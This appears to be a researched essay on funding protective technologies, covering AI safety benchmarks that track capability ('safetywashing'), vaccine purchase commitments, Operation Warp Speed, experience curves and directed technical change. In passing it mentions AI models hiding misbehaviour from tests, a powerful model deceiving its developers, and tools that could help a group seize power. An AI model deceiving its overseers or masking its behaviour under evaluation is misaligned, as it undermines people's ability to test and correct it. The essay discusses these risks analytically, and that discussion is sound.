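Those who defend this kind of work distinguish what an AI system can do from how well people can direct it towards a goal. A powerful system that takes its instructions too literally could be disastrous, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) sets out this argument and several objections to it. One is that people prefer intelligent answers, so training a model to please them also makes it more capable. Another is that many of the preferences concern commercial tasks, such as writing code or summarising documents. A third is that people sometimes prefer things that are bad for them, such as addictive apps.

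Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that holding it back would have done little good, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they discovered what it could do. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to find some such method eventually. It is unclear how much earlier it arrived because safety researchers worked on it, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

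AI companies make the related argument that they need to build more advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. Nielsen agrees that this may help them make their own systems safe. But he thinks it is also likely to be destabilising, because others will then build equally capable systems without the same care.

#### What the benchmarks measured

Ren and colleagues thought verbal arguments like these were a poor way to identify safety research, and tried to replace them with measurements. They gave 26 chat models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to combine the results into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the order was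 identical, and −100% that it was reversed.

| What the benchmark tests (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
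| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 68% on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and warned that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive to present ordinary AI research as safety work.

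How closely calibration tracks accuracy can depend heavily on the measure used. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure had only 20%. The Brier score tracks accuracy because it combines error from misplaced confidence with error from not knowing the answer. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 99% gets a better score despite being overconfident, because its error is only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09², or about 0.10.

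A high correlation suggests that a problem will shrink as AI advances, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. But it doesn't show that work on the problem speeds up AI. To find out whether a safety method also raises capability, researchers would have to test the same model before and after applying the method. Even that test wouldn't measure the effect on investment, which many critics of human feedback worry about most.

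#### What later studies found

Research on newer models has given more reason to doubt that models become safer as they become more capable. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but averaged 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

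Other studies suggest that the benchmarks' names are a poor guide to what they measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to test the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Results on BBQ-accuracy, a widely used bias test, matched results on reasoning tests more closely than they matched results on other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only measure of bias that AI companies report when they release a model.

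In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In one benchmark, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. How closely scores tracked capability again depended on the measure. The correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 for accuracy on safe and unsafe records combined, but only 0.16 for the ability to recognise the safe ones.

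Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that disappeared with more models. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The weaker results in *Safetywashing* should be treated cautiously too, because with 26 models chance alone often produces correlations of 20% in either direction.

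### Tests a funder could apply

Sandberg suggests looking for technologies that act directly on the problem. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could stop an attacker from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. The effects of a general-purpose technology such as the internet are much harder to predict because they depend on so many other things. It also helps if people can agree on how to measure success, and if there is already a working technology to improve.

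Nielsen's cases suggest that a funder should ask who could misuse or withhold a technology, and what a rival would do on learning it was coming. If both sides will have the technology, the funder should also ask whether defenders could ever cover every point of attack. For AI safety research, Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new benchmark's correlation with capability. A funder could also ask applicants to test their method on a fixed model and report whether it makes the model more capable as well as safer.

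Since any of these judgements may be wrong, Nielsen recommends repeating them regularly and getting independent opinions from people with different backgrounds. He also suggests studying which past technologies had surprising effects, and perhaps using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. A market may not help much with a risk thirty years away, because few people want to wait that long to be paid. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, similarly suggests that regulators could authorise a technology on condition that they review its effects periodically. A funder could do the same by paying for a project in stages.

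Sandberg argues that many independent funders also help, because a good project needs only one of them to recognise it. If each of five funders has a 40% chance of backing a protective project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. But more funders also make it more likely that someone backs a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of the five has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 41%. Sharing evidence before deciding would reduce that risk, though it might also lead all five to make the same mistake.

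CFCs would have passed most of these tests in 1930. They directly reduced the danger of poisonous leaks from refrigerators, anyone could measure the improvement, and they worked in a machine that already existed. No enemy had a reason to respond to them. Regular reviews might have caught the damage to the ozone layer earlier, but only if the reviewers had thought to ask what happens to the coolant in the stratosphere.

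## How can protective technologies be made to arrive sooner?

A funder who has found a technology that will probably protect people still needs to know its counterfactual speed-up, which is how much sooner it would arrive with their money than without it. Funders can easily overestimate this by assuming that the technology would not have arrived without them. If a foundation starts paying for a new virus detector in 2027 and engineers finish it in 2030, but a company would have released a similar one in 2031 anyway, the speed-up is one year.

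The same money might do more for a detector that no company wants to build. Suppose nobody else would finish it until 2040, and a grant has a one-in-four chance of getting it done by 2032. The grant then brings the detector forward by two years on average, even though the project will probably fail.

Spending very large sums can make a technology arrive much sooner. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each hastened their technology by a decade or more, but he calls them bad examples because both came out of an arms race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. People who fund protective technology usually have far less money, so whether they choose neglected work matters a great deal.

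### What the market leaves out

Companies tend to neglect a protective technology when they can't collect much of its value. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, give the example of antibiotics. Existing ones are cheap and often still work, and doctors would keep a new one in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it. A good new antibiotic would therefore sell slowly, even though having it available makes everyone safer. Economists call such a benefit to people other than the decision-makers an externality.

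Vaccines have the same problem and a few others. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) point out that the people most at risk may be too poor to pay, and that unvaccinated people still benefit when their neighbours stop spreading the disease. Governments also press a company to lower its price after it has paid to develop a vaccine. A company that expects this will invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem.

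Even a product that nearly everyone wants may earn its makers only a small share of its value. Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19*, estimate that vaccines and treatments were worth about $1.3 trillion to the United States in their first year of wide use, with about $370 billion from longer lives and $930 billion from extra economic activity. The companies that made them earned tens of billions. The method is crude because it compares the year from April 2021 with the second half of 2020 and credits the whole improvement to medicine. Even if the estimate were several times too high, though, the makers' share would still be small.

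Defences against rare disasters are probably neglected even more, because they may have no customers until the disaster happens. Sandberg also suggests looking at subjects that few people have studied, since researchers tend to learn the most from the first investigations. He considers unglamorous work a good sign.

### Push and pull funding

Research subsidies and carbon taxes influence what whole industries work on. A funder who wants one technology in particular has two more direct options. Push funding pays for research in advance, usually with grants. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay for a result, for example by offering a prize or committing to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

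Suppose a vaccine would cost $500 million to develop. A funder that pays for this with a grant loses the $500 million if the research fails. If the funder instead promises $1 billion for a working vaccine, it pays nothing for failure, and a company that sees a 50% chance of success would break even on average. A company that privately puts its chances at 20% would turn down the promise, which would be worth only $200 million on average, but it might still take the grant.

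Pull funding is therefore useful when researchers know more than the funder about what is likely to work. It is less useful to a small laboratory that can't raise the first $500 million, and it works only if companies trust the funder to pay many years later. Kremer and colleagues see it as a supplement to push funding.

#### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccines

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, WHO estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year, Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for vaccines against it. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder had helped design it.

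To get a share of the fund, a company had to sign a ten-year contract to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Its share of the fund equaled the share of the expected yearly need, 200 million doses, that it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010, so each was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, enough for about 64 million of the 300 million doses in each contract.

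The designers linked the money to capacity because, with a simple bonus on every dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the entire $1.5 billion.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and Gavi was distributing enough for more than 50 million children a year. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation of the scheme, found that the new vaccines became available in Gavi's countries one year later than in rich ones. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had taken nine years. The evaluation estimated that the vaccines had prevented 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by 2015, and Kremer and colleagues estimated 700,000 by 2020.

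Those deaths reflect the vaccines' effect, and people disagree about how much of it would have happened without the commitment. The evaluators broadly agree that the commitment did little for invention. GSK and Pfizer already had vaccines in late-stage trials when the donors chose the disease, and Boston Consulting Group concluded that the scheme had "very little influence" on research and development. Gavi's final evaluation also found no evidence that it had accelerated new products. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, didn't qualify until 2019, and the institute had also received substantial push funding.

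The scheme seems to have done more for supply and uptake, though this is harder to measure. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which Gavi bought in roughly the same years without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had caught up as slowly as rotavirus coverage did, about 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

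The two diseases differ, though, and countries may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more. Gavi's evaluators thought it plausible that demand would have been high even without the commitment. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent $1.18 billion on the vaccine from its other funds, more than the $851 million the commitment had paid out. Kremer and colleagues admit they have no valid counterfactual, but argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of hastening it would have justified the scheme.

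A rough calculation supports them. Dividing $1.5 billion by 12 million healthy years gives about $125 for each year. If the commitment caused only a tenth of the difference from rotavirus, each healthy year cost $1,250. WHO calls a health measure highly cost-effective if a healthy year costs less than a country's yearly income per person, which is near $1,250 in some of the poorer countries. The calculation leaves out the cost of buying the rest of the vaccine and delivering it.

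Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, is much more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 but was too expensive for poor countries. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. MSF thinks a better-informed negotiator might have got the vaccine for less than $3.50.

Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been a worse mistake than offering too much. Under their assumptions, a price of $2 would have been a mistake if it created even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. They agree that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price, since both kept supplying the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90.

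Some of the shortages came from a conflict between two of the scheme's aims, supplying the vaccine quickly and making it cheaper. The organisers held back part of the contracts to attract a third manufacturer, which they hoped would lower prices. Boston Consulting Group reported that GSK and Pfizer expanded their factories less than they might have as a result. MSF reports that supplies fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. An estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

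#### Operation Warp Speed

The American government combined push and pull funding in May 2020, when it launched Operation Warp Speed to hasten vaccines against COVID-19. It backed six candidates based on three technologies, in case one of the technologies failed. Moderna received nearly $1 billion in research aid and a contract worth up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, according to *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*. Pfizer's deal was pull funding, in which the government agreed to pay $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine.

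Developers usually test a vaccine in three phases, each with more volunteers than the last. They tend to run the phases one after another because the earlier ones help show whether the later ones, which are very expensive, are worth the money. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how companies developing Covid-19 vaccines overlapped the phases. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 had done so before finishing phase 1. One took three weeks to review data that might normally have taken it six months. At least half began testing on people before completing certain animal studies, in some cases relying on data from other vaccines of the same type. The companies still ran large trials, and the first two vaccines were about 95% effective.

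Companies also began making vaccine in bulk during the trials, and in some cases the government took on the financial risk. If a vaccine had failed its trials, taxpayers would have paid for millions of useless doses.

This was a reasonable gamble because each month was worth so much. The White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20* puts the benefit of getting vaccines one month sooner at $155 billion. Nagar and colleagues report that purchase orders eventually reached $29.2 billion. On these figures, the orders would pay for themselves if they brought vaccination forward by about six days. The $155 billion estimate comes from government economists judging their own government's programme, but the estimate by Philipson and colleagues works out at about $109 billion a month, and the orders would then break even if they brought vaccination forward by just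 over a week.

The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. The previous record for a new vaccine was four years, according to *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19*. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* reports that authorisation typically takes a decade or more.

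Operation Warp Speed wasn't responsible for all of that difference. Nagar and colleagues note that companies could already expect enormous demand, and that governments had paid for decades of research on the technology, including the fatty particles that carry the vaccine into cells. The program may have sped up vaccination by only a matter of months, but that would still be a large gain. One simulation suggests that starting vaccinations 30 to 90 days earlier would have prevented between 53,000 and 130,000 American deaths by July 2021.

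Money couldn't speed up everything. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. One factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to be ready within a week, and there were too few plants to put the vaccine into vials. Governments would have needed to deal with these bottlenecks before the pandemic. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the programme for doing little to prepare for the next disease, because it was temporary, reactive and specific to COVID-19.

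### Getting cheaper with practice

Some protective technologies already exist but cost too much for most people to use, as solar power did for decades. Sandberg cites Swanson's law, which holds that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% every time the total number shipped doubles. Economists call this kind of pattern an experience curve, and many other industries have one.

If a panel costs C today, it will cost C × 0.8^n after cumulative production has doubled n times. Ten doublings cut the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original. By then, factories will have made about a thousand times as many panels as at the start, so somebody has to buy a great many while they are still expensive.

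Governments can make solar panels cheap sooner by subsidising early purchases. Suppose factories have made 1 gigawatt of panels so far and charge $1 a watt, but ordinary buyers will pay only 41 cents. The price will reach 41 cents after total production has doubled four times, which means making another 15 gigawatts. Those panels would cost about $8.2 billion, of which ordinary buyers would pay about $6.1 billion and the government about $2 billion. After that, the panels would sell without subsidies. If a few specialised buyers would otherwise have doubled total production every five years, and subsidies double it every two, the price reaches 41 cents after 8 years instead of 20.

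Subsidies lower prices much more when they come early. One extra gigawatt of solar panels cuts the price by 20% if factories have made only one gigawatt before, but by about 0.03% if they have made a thousand. So buying panels now, when the industry is enormous, would hasten cheap solar power very little. Subsidizing a new technology with few customers might do more, provided that factories can make it in large numbers. Experience curves are less relevant to something that people build only once.

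#### Does buying really lower the price?

An experience curve shows that price falls as total output grows, but it doesn't show which causes the other. People also buy more solar panels because they have become cheaper. Suppose the price falls by 7% a year for unrelated reasons, such as better materials from other industries, and total output doubles every three years in response. The price will then fall by about 20% per doubling, as Swanson's law predicts, even though factories have learned nothing from making panels. In that case, a government that subsidised purchases would get more panels but wouldn't make them cheaper to produce.

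American production in the Second World War offers a partial test, because the army ordered tanks and aircraft according to the needs of the war, more or less regardless of price. François Lafond and two other economists attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time. If the same were true of solar panels, the experience gained from ten doublings of cumulative production would reduce the price to about a third, instead of a ninth. Subsidised buying would still lower prices, but a government that relied on the simple curve would overestimate by how much.

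Solar panels are also quite different from tanks. Sandberg lists many possible causes of experience curves, including practice, standard designs and savings that spread from similar products, and their importance probably varies between industries. He thinks sales and falling prices reinforced each other in solar power.

### Hastening protective uses of AI

AI companies are already building many useful tools, so it is harder for a donor to make a difference there. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that there is still room to hasten particular applications that could reduce existential risk. Examples include tools that forecast new dangers, help rival countries negotiate, check that they are keeping to a treaty, or automate research on AI safety.

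One way to hasten a protective AI tool is to collect the data developers need to train it. For example, a large set of mistakes that people have identified in past decisions could help developers build an AI adviser that warns leaders about serious mistakes. Tests that grade a tool's performance also help, because developers can train their systems on them automatically and often compete for the best score.

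Programmers can also improve a model's scaffolding, the software around it that lets it do things like divide a job into steps or use other programs. The next model may make this work obsolete, but a few months of better performance could be worth having at a critical time.

As AI systems do more of the research, progress on each problem will increasingly depend on how much computing power people give it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest persuading companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective work. People may also not use a good tool because it is awkward or because they don't trust it with private information. In those cases, a better interface or stronger privacy protection might do more good than a better model.

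#### Months or years

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools fairly soon after they become possible. They think the speed-up might be only a few weeks or months for tools that are fashionable or obviously profitable, and "many months or even years" for tools that are harder to envision or make less money. These are informed but untested guesses. When AI is advancing quickly, even a few months may be enough to get a defence working before the danger arrives.

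Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several ways even this speed-up could disappear. A donor's project may only replace one that a company would have paid for, or AI may soon make the same work so cheap that it hardly matters who did it first. New methods can also make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. The appendices suggest choosing applications with weak commercial incentives and prioritizing funding for things that will probably stay useful, such as good datasets, over improvements that fit only one model.

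Another appendix is about whether this work would hasten AI in general. A negotiation tool probably wouldn't hasten it much, because although it might attract some investment to AI, it would also occupy talented people who could have been making models more powerful. Automating safety research is riskier, because the same methods may help automate other AI research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the preparation people lose if powerful AI also comes earlier. They expect the answer to differ between applications and don't give a general one. They also warn that some coordination tools could help a small group seize power.

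#### What is hard to measure is hard to hasten

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry that safety research will fall behind as AI takes over more of the work. Progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability. Researchers can count how many programming problems a new model solves, but if it misbehaves less often in tests, it may have become either safer or better at hiding what it does.

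This weakens one method that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend, which is to write tests that a computer can mark. Such tests are a powerful way to hasten an application, but they are hardest to write for some of the research that people most want to hasten. More computing power may not help much either if nobody can tell which results are good.

It isn't yet clear how large the problem is. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They recommend that companies start by surveying their staff and testing AI systems on both safety research and other research. Companies could also run randomised trials in which only some researchers have help from AI, though these would take much more effort.

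### One willing funder is enough

Chan and colleagues' recommendations need the cooperation of AI companies, but many protective projects don't need anyone's permission. Sandberg says the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing for such projects, since a good one needs only one willing funder. He also thinks hastening research is easier politically than slowing it, because scientists welcome new money but resist cuts to their field.

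But one funder is enough only if it can afford the project. A foundation could pay for a dataset by itself, but the pneumococcal commitment took six donors, and few institutions other than large governments could have placed $29 billion of vaccine orders.

The pneumococcal vaccine is still getting cheaper and reaching more children. The extra payments from the original fund have ended, but the supply contracts run until 2029. Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*, published in July 2026, reports that 71% of the world's infants received three doses in 2025, up from 69% the year before. The Serum Institute now offers the vaccine to Gavi's countries for $1.55 a dose, less than half the original maximum. The third manufacturer has brought the price down considerably since 2020, when MSF's complaint that the fund did little for competition was fair. But 23 low- and middle-income countries,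 including China, still don't offer the vaccine.

Some companies have applied the same idea to climate change. Nagar and colleagues mention Frontier, an advance market commitment that firms including Stripe and McKinsey launched to create demand for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In 2022, its founders pledged to spend $925 million by 2030. Frontier pays some young companies small amounts in advance, which is closer to push funding, but it pays for its larger contracts when suppliers deliver. Most suppliers were still tiny when it began, so early purchases could plausibly move them along an experience curve, if carbon removal has one.

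Funding for AI safety has been much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from the government and its partners, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It offers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power, so it is mostly push funding. A large purchase commitment would be difficult to write for this research because there is no agreed test that an AI system would pass only if it were safe, whereas Gavi could list the strains of bacteria that a vaccine had to cover.

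## Can research be turned from one direction to another?

The Alignment Project offers money for AI safety research, but many of the people who could do that research already work on something else. A funder has to draw some of them away or train new ones, and would like the change to last after the grants end. Economists study this problem in the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size and policy influence which technologies people develop.

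The best-known application is to climate change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) describes an economy that can use either clean or dirty technology. Without policy, people keep improving the dirty kind until pollution ruins the environment. The economists found that a government can sometimes prevent this with temporary taxes and subsidies.

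### Why research keeps to its path

Each year in the model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines. Successful inventors profit from their patents, so scientists go wherever they expect to earn more. The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

(η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

where c stands for clean and d for dirty. Scientists choose clean research if the whole expression is above 1.

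The η term compares how likely a project is to succeed in each field. The p term compares the prices of clean and dirty energy, because a machine earns its inventor more when its product sells for a higher price. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production relies on machines instead of labour. The L term compares the sizes of the two markets, measured by how many workers use each kind of machine. The A term compares how good the existing technologies are. Inventors build on earlier inventions, so a 10% improvement is worth more if the machine was already good.

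Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, so the A term is 0.5, and projects are equally likely to succeed in both fields. If α is one third, clean energy costs about 59% more because it is harder to make, and the price term is 2. The price term cancels the A term exactly, as it always does in the version of the model in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), so the result depends on market size.

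Market size depends on how readily buyers switch between the two products, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the price of dirty energy relative to clean energy reduces its relative use by about 3%. In this example the L term is then about 0.4, so clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. An engineer who improves a part for coal plants has many more customers than one who improves a part for solar panels. Scientists therefore work on dirty technology, and the resulting improvements make clean research even less profitable the next year.

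### How a temporary policy could switch it

To attract scientists in this example, a government would have to multiply the profits from clean research by about 2.5, a subsidy of about 150%. A 36% tax on dirty energy would have roughly the same effect on research, because it also enlarges the market for clean energy. Once the scientists move, clean technology improves by 2% a year while dirty technology stops improving, so clean technology catches up after 35 years. Scientists then stay with it even if the government ends the policy, because clean technology now has the larger market.

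Acemoglu and colleagues recommend using a tax and a subsidy together. A tax high enough to redirect research on its own would cut production by more than the pollution justifies. But a tax that only covers the cost of pollution isn't enough, because inventors aren't paid for what later inventors learn from them. Much of the value of a better solar panel today lies in the better panels that other people will develop from it. If the world is moving away from gas, fewer later inventions will build on an improvement to a gas plant, so less of its value goes unpaid.

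Delay makes the switch more expensive. If the government waits ten years while dirty technology improves by 2% a year, clean technology will be only 41% as productive as dirty technology. Catching up will take 45 years, and the subsidy will have to start at about 230%.

The policy can be temporary only if the products are close substitutes, which in the model means that ε is at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 in this example. With ε at 3, a 2% yearly improvement in clean technology eventually makes dirty production shrink by about 2% a year. With ε at 1.2, dirty production keeps growing by about 0.4% a year even if nobody improves dirty machines, because a richer economy uses more of both products, so the government would have to intervene permanently. If people can't use one product without the other, only an end to economic growth prevents the disaster.

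Energy seems to be one of the easier cases. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite estimates of ε between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy in general, and above 3 for electricity. They also point out that the model has a fixed number of scientists, so everyone who takes up clean research must leave dirty research. In reality, a subsidy might bring new people into clean research while the scientists doing dirty research carry on as before.

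### Evidence from energy and cars

Acemoglu and colleagues cite air conditioners as early evidence that research can be redirected. Manufacturers found ways to make the units cheaper while energy prices were stable, but turned to making them more efficient after oil prices jumped in the 1970s.

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) looked for the same response in American patents from 1970 to 1994. He studied 11 technologies, including solar energy, heat pumps and waste heat recovery, and used citations between patents to estimate how useful the existing knowledge in each field was. Both higher energy prices and better existing knowledge led to more patents. A 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased these technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5%, and more than half of the increase came within five years.

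National figures like these can mislead because a recession or boom may affect both energy prices and invention. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing car companies. Toyota sells a large share of its cars in Japan and General Motors in the United States, so a change in Japanese fuel tax matters more to Toyota. The economists used such differences to calculate a separate fuel price for each company. They then counted each company's patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, which they called clean, and for internal combustion engines, which they called dirty. To leave out minor inventions, they counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

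A company whose customers faced 10% higher fuel prices applied for about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Clean patents started from a low base, so the increase was small in number. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of research they had done before, as the model predicts, and to follow other companies in the countries where their inventors lived. So a government that persuades a few companies to change direction may influence their neighbours too.

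Some cleaner technologies can also draw research away from the cleanest ones. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a study of the American shale gas boom, which made natural gas cheap from about 2009. Gas is much cleaner than coal, so emissions fell at first. But cheap gas also enlarged the market for fossil fuel power plants, and from 2011 green electricity patents fell substantially relative to fossil fuel ones. The study's model predicts that the boom will eventually increase emissions. A funder considering a somewhat safer substitute should therefore ask whether it would discourage work on a much safer one.

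### What it costs to move a scientist

In the model, scientists can change fields freely every year. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured how willing real scientists are to do this. He studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists' earlier publications with the subject of each competition and recorded who applied.

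The amount of money on offer had some effect on whether scientists applied, but how close the subject was to their own work mattered much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the subject had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile for closeness. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million before changing 30% of their work, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that even a qualitatively small change took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

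Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four or five years. A single grant pays for a project without changing what will be profitable or prestigious afterwards, so it isn't surprising that scientists drift back. In the climate model, the change lasts only because the government keeps up the subsidy until clean technology overtakes dirty technology.

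The $4 million also pays for research. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted competitions may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the cost of moving them to new topics. Scientists can also switch topics quickly when they have a strong reason, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but this doesn't help much with preparing for a disease that hasn't infected anyone yet.

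Myers knows of no grant that pays scientists to change their laboratory's focus without requiring new results. Such a grant might be a good use of money for a neglected field. Recruiting students before they specialise would probably be cheaper, but it is slow. If careers last 30 years, only about 3% of a field's scientists are new each year. Persuading a fifth of these newcomers to work on protective technology would shift about 7% of the field in ten years.

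#### When the money goes into wages

More money for research doesn't always buy much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. When a government spends more, some of the money raises the wages of people who were already doing research. Using American survey data on wages, he found that this effect was especially large for physicists and aeronautical engineers, many of whom worked on defence. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, wages did not rise in this way for mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence.

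Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. A programme credited with 100 inventions would then have produced between 67 and 77. Government funding raises researchers' wages, and companies that don't receive it must pay those higher wages too, so they do less research of their own.

This last effect could be useful to someone who wants to redirect research. If a funder hires machine learning researchers to work on safety, AI companies have to pay more for the people who remain, which might slow their other work slightly. But small companies developing protective tools would have to pay more too, and they can probably afford it less.

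### Where catastrophic risks differ from climate change

People were already paying for electricity when governments began to subsidise solar power, so panels could take customers from coal once they became cheap enough. Subsidies also helped lower the price of panels, which fell as manufacturers gained experience. Pandemic defence often has no paying customers until a pandemic begins, so the market-size term in the formula is close to zero. The subsidy in the model is a percentage of profits, so even a 150% subsidy would add almost nothing. Governments would have to pay for the research directly or promise to buy the product, possibly for as long as the threat lasts.

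Unlike cheap solar power, which takes business away from coal, a cheap vaccine doesn't take business away from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. So hastening the vaccine won't necessarily draw scientists out of risky research, even if it makes everyone safer. Even if most of them left, the few remaining laboratories could still cause a pandemic.

Taxes are harder to use as well. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, and companies can calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a virus experiment or a new AI model adds to the risk of catastrophe, so a government wouldn't know what to tax or how much.

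AI safety has a partial market, because customers want AI systems that are both powerful and reliable. Economists call two things that people want together complements. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous show that when technologies are complements, profits tend to attract research to whichever one is behind. Their example is energy-saving machinery, where they think a carbon price can achieve most of the shift without a research subsidy. If AI systems' safety fell far behind their power, companies might likewise find safety research more profitable.

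Market pressure has worked well for aircraft safety. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and Nielsen recalls that three crashed in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets. Nielsen thinks markets are good at improving safety when the danger to customers is immediate and obvious. They do badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people who never bought the product. A company can stop using an AI model that keeps inventing facts, but it can't easily tell whether a more powerful successor would deceive its developers. Customers will therefore pay for some safety research, but not for much of the work that matters for catastrophic risk.

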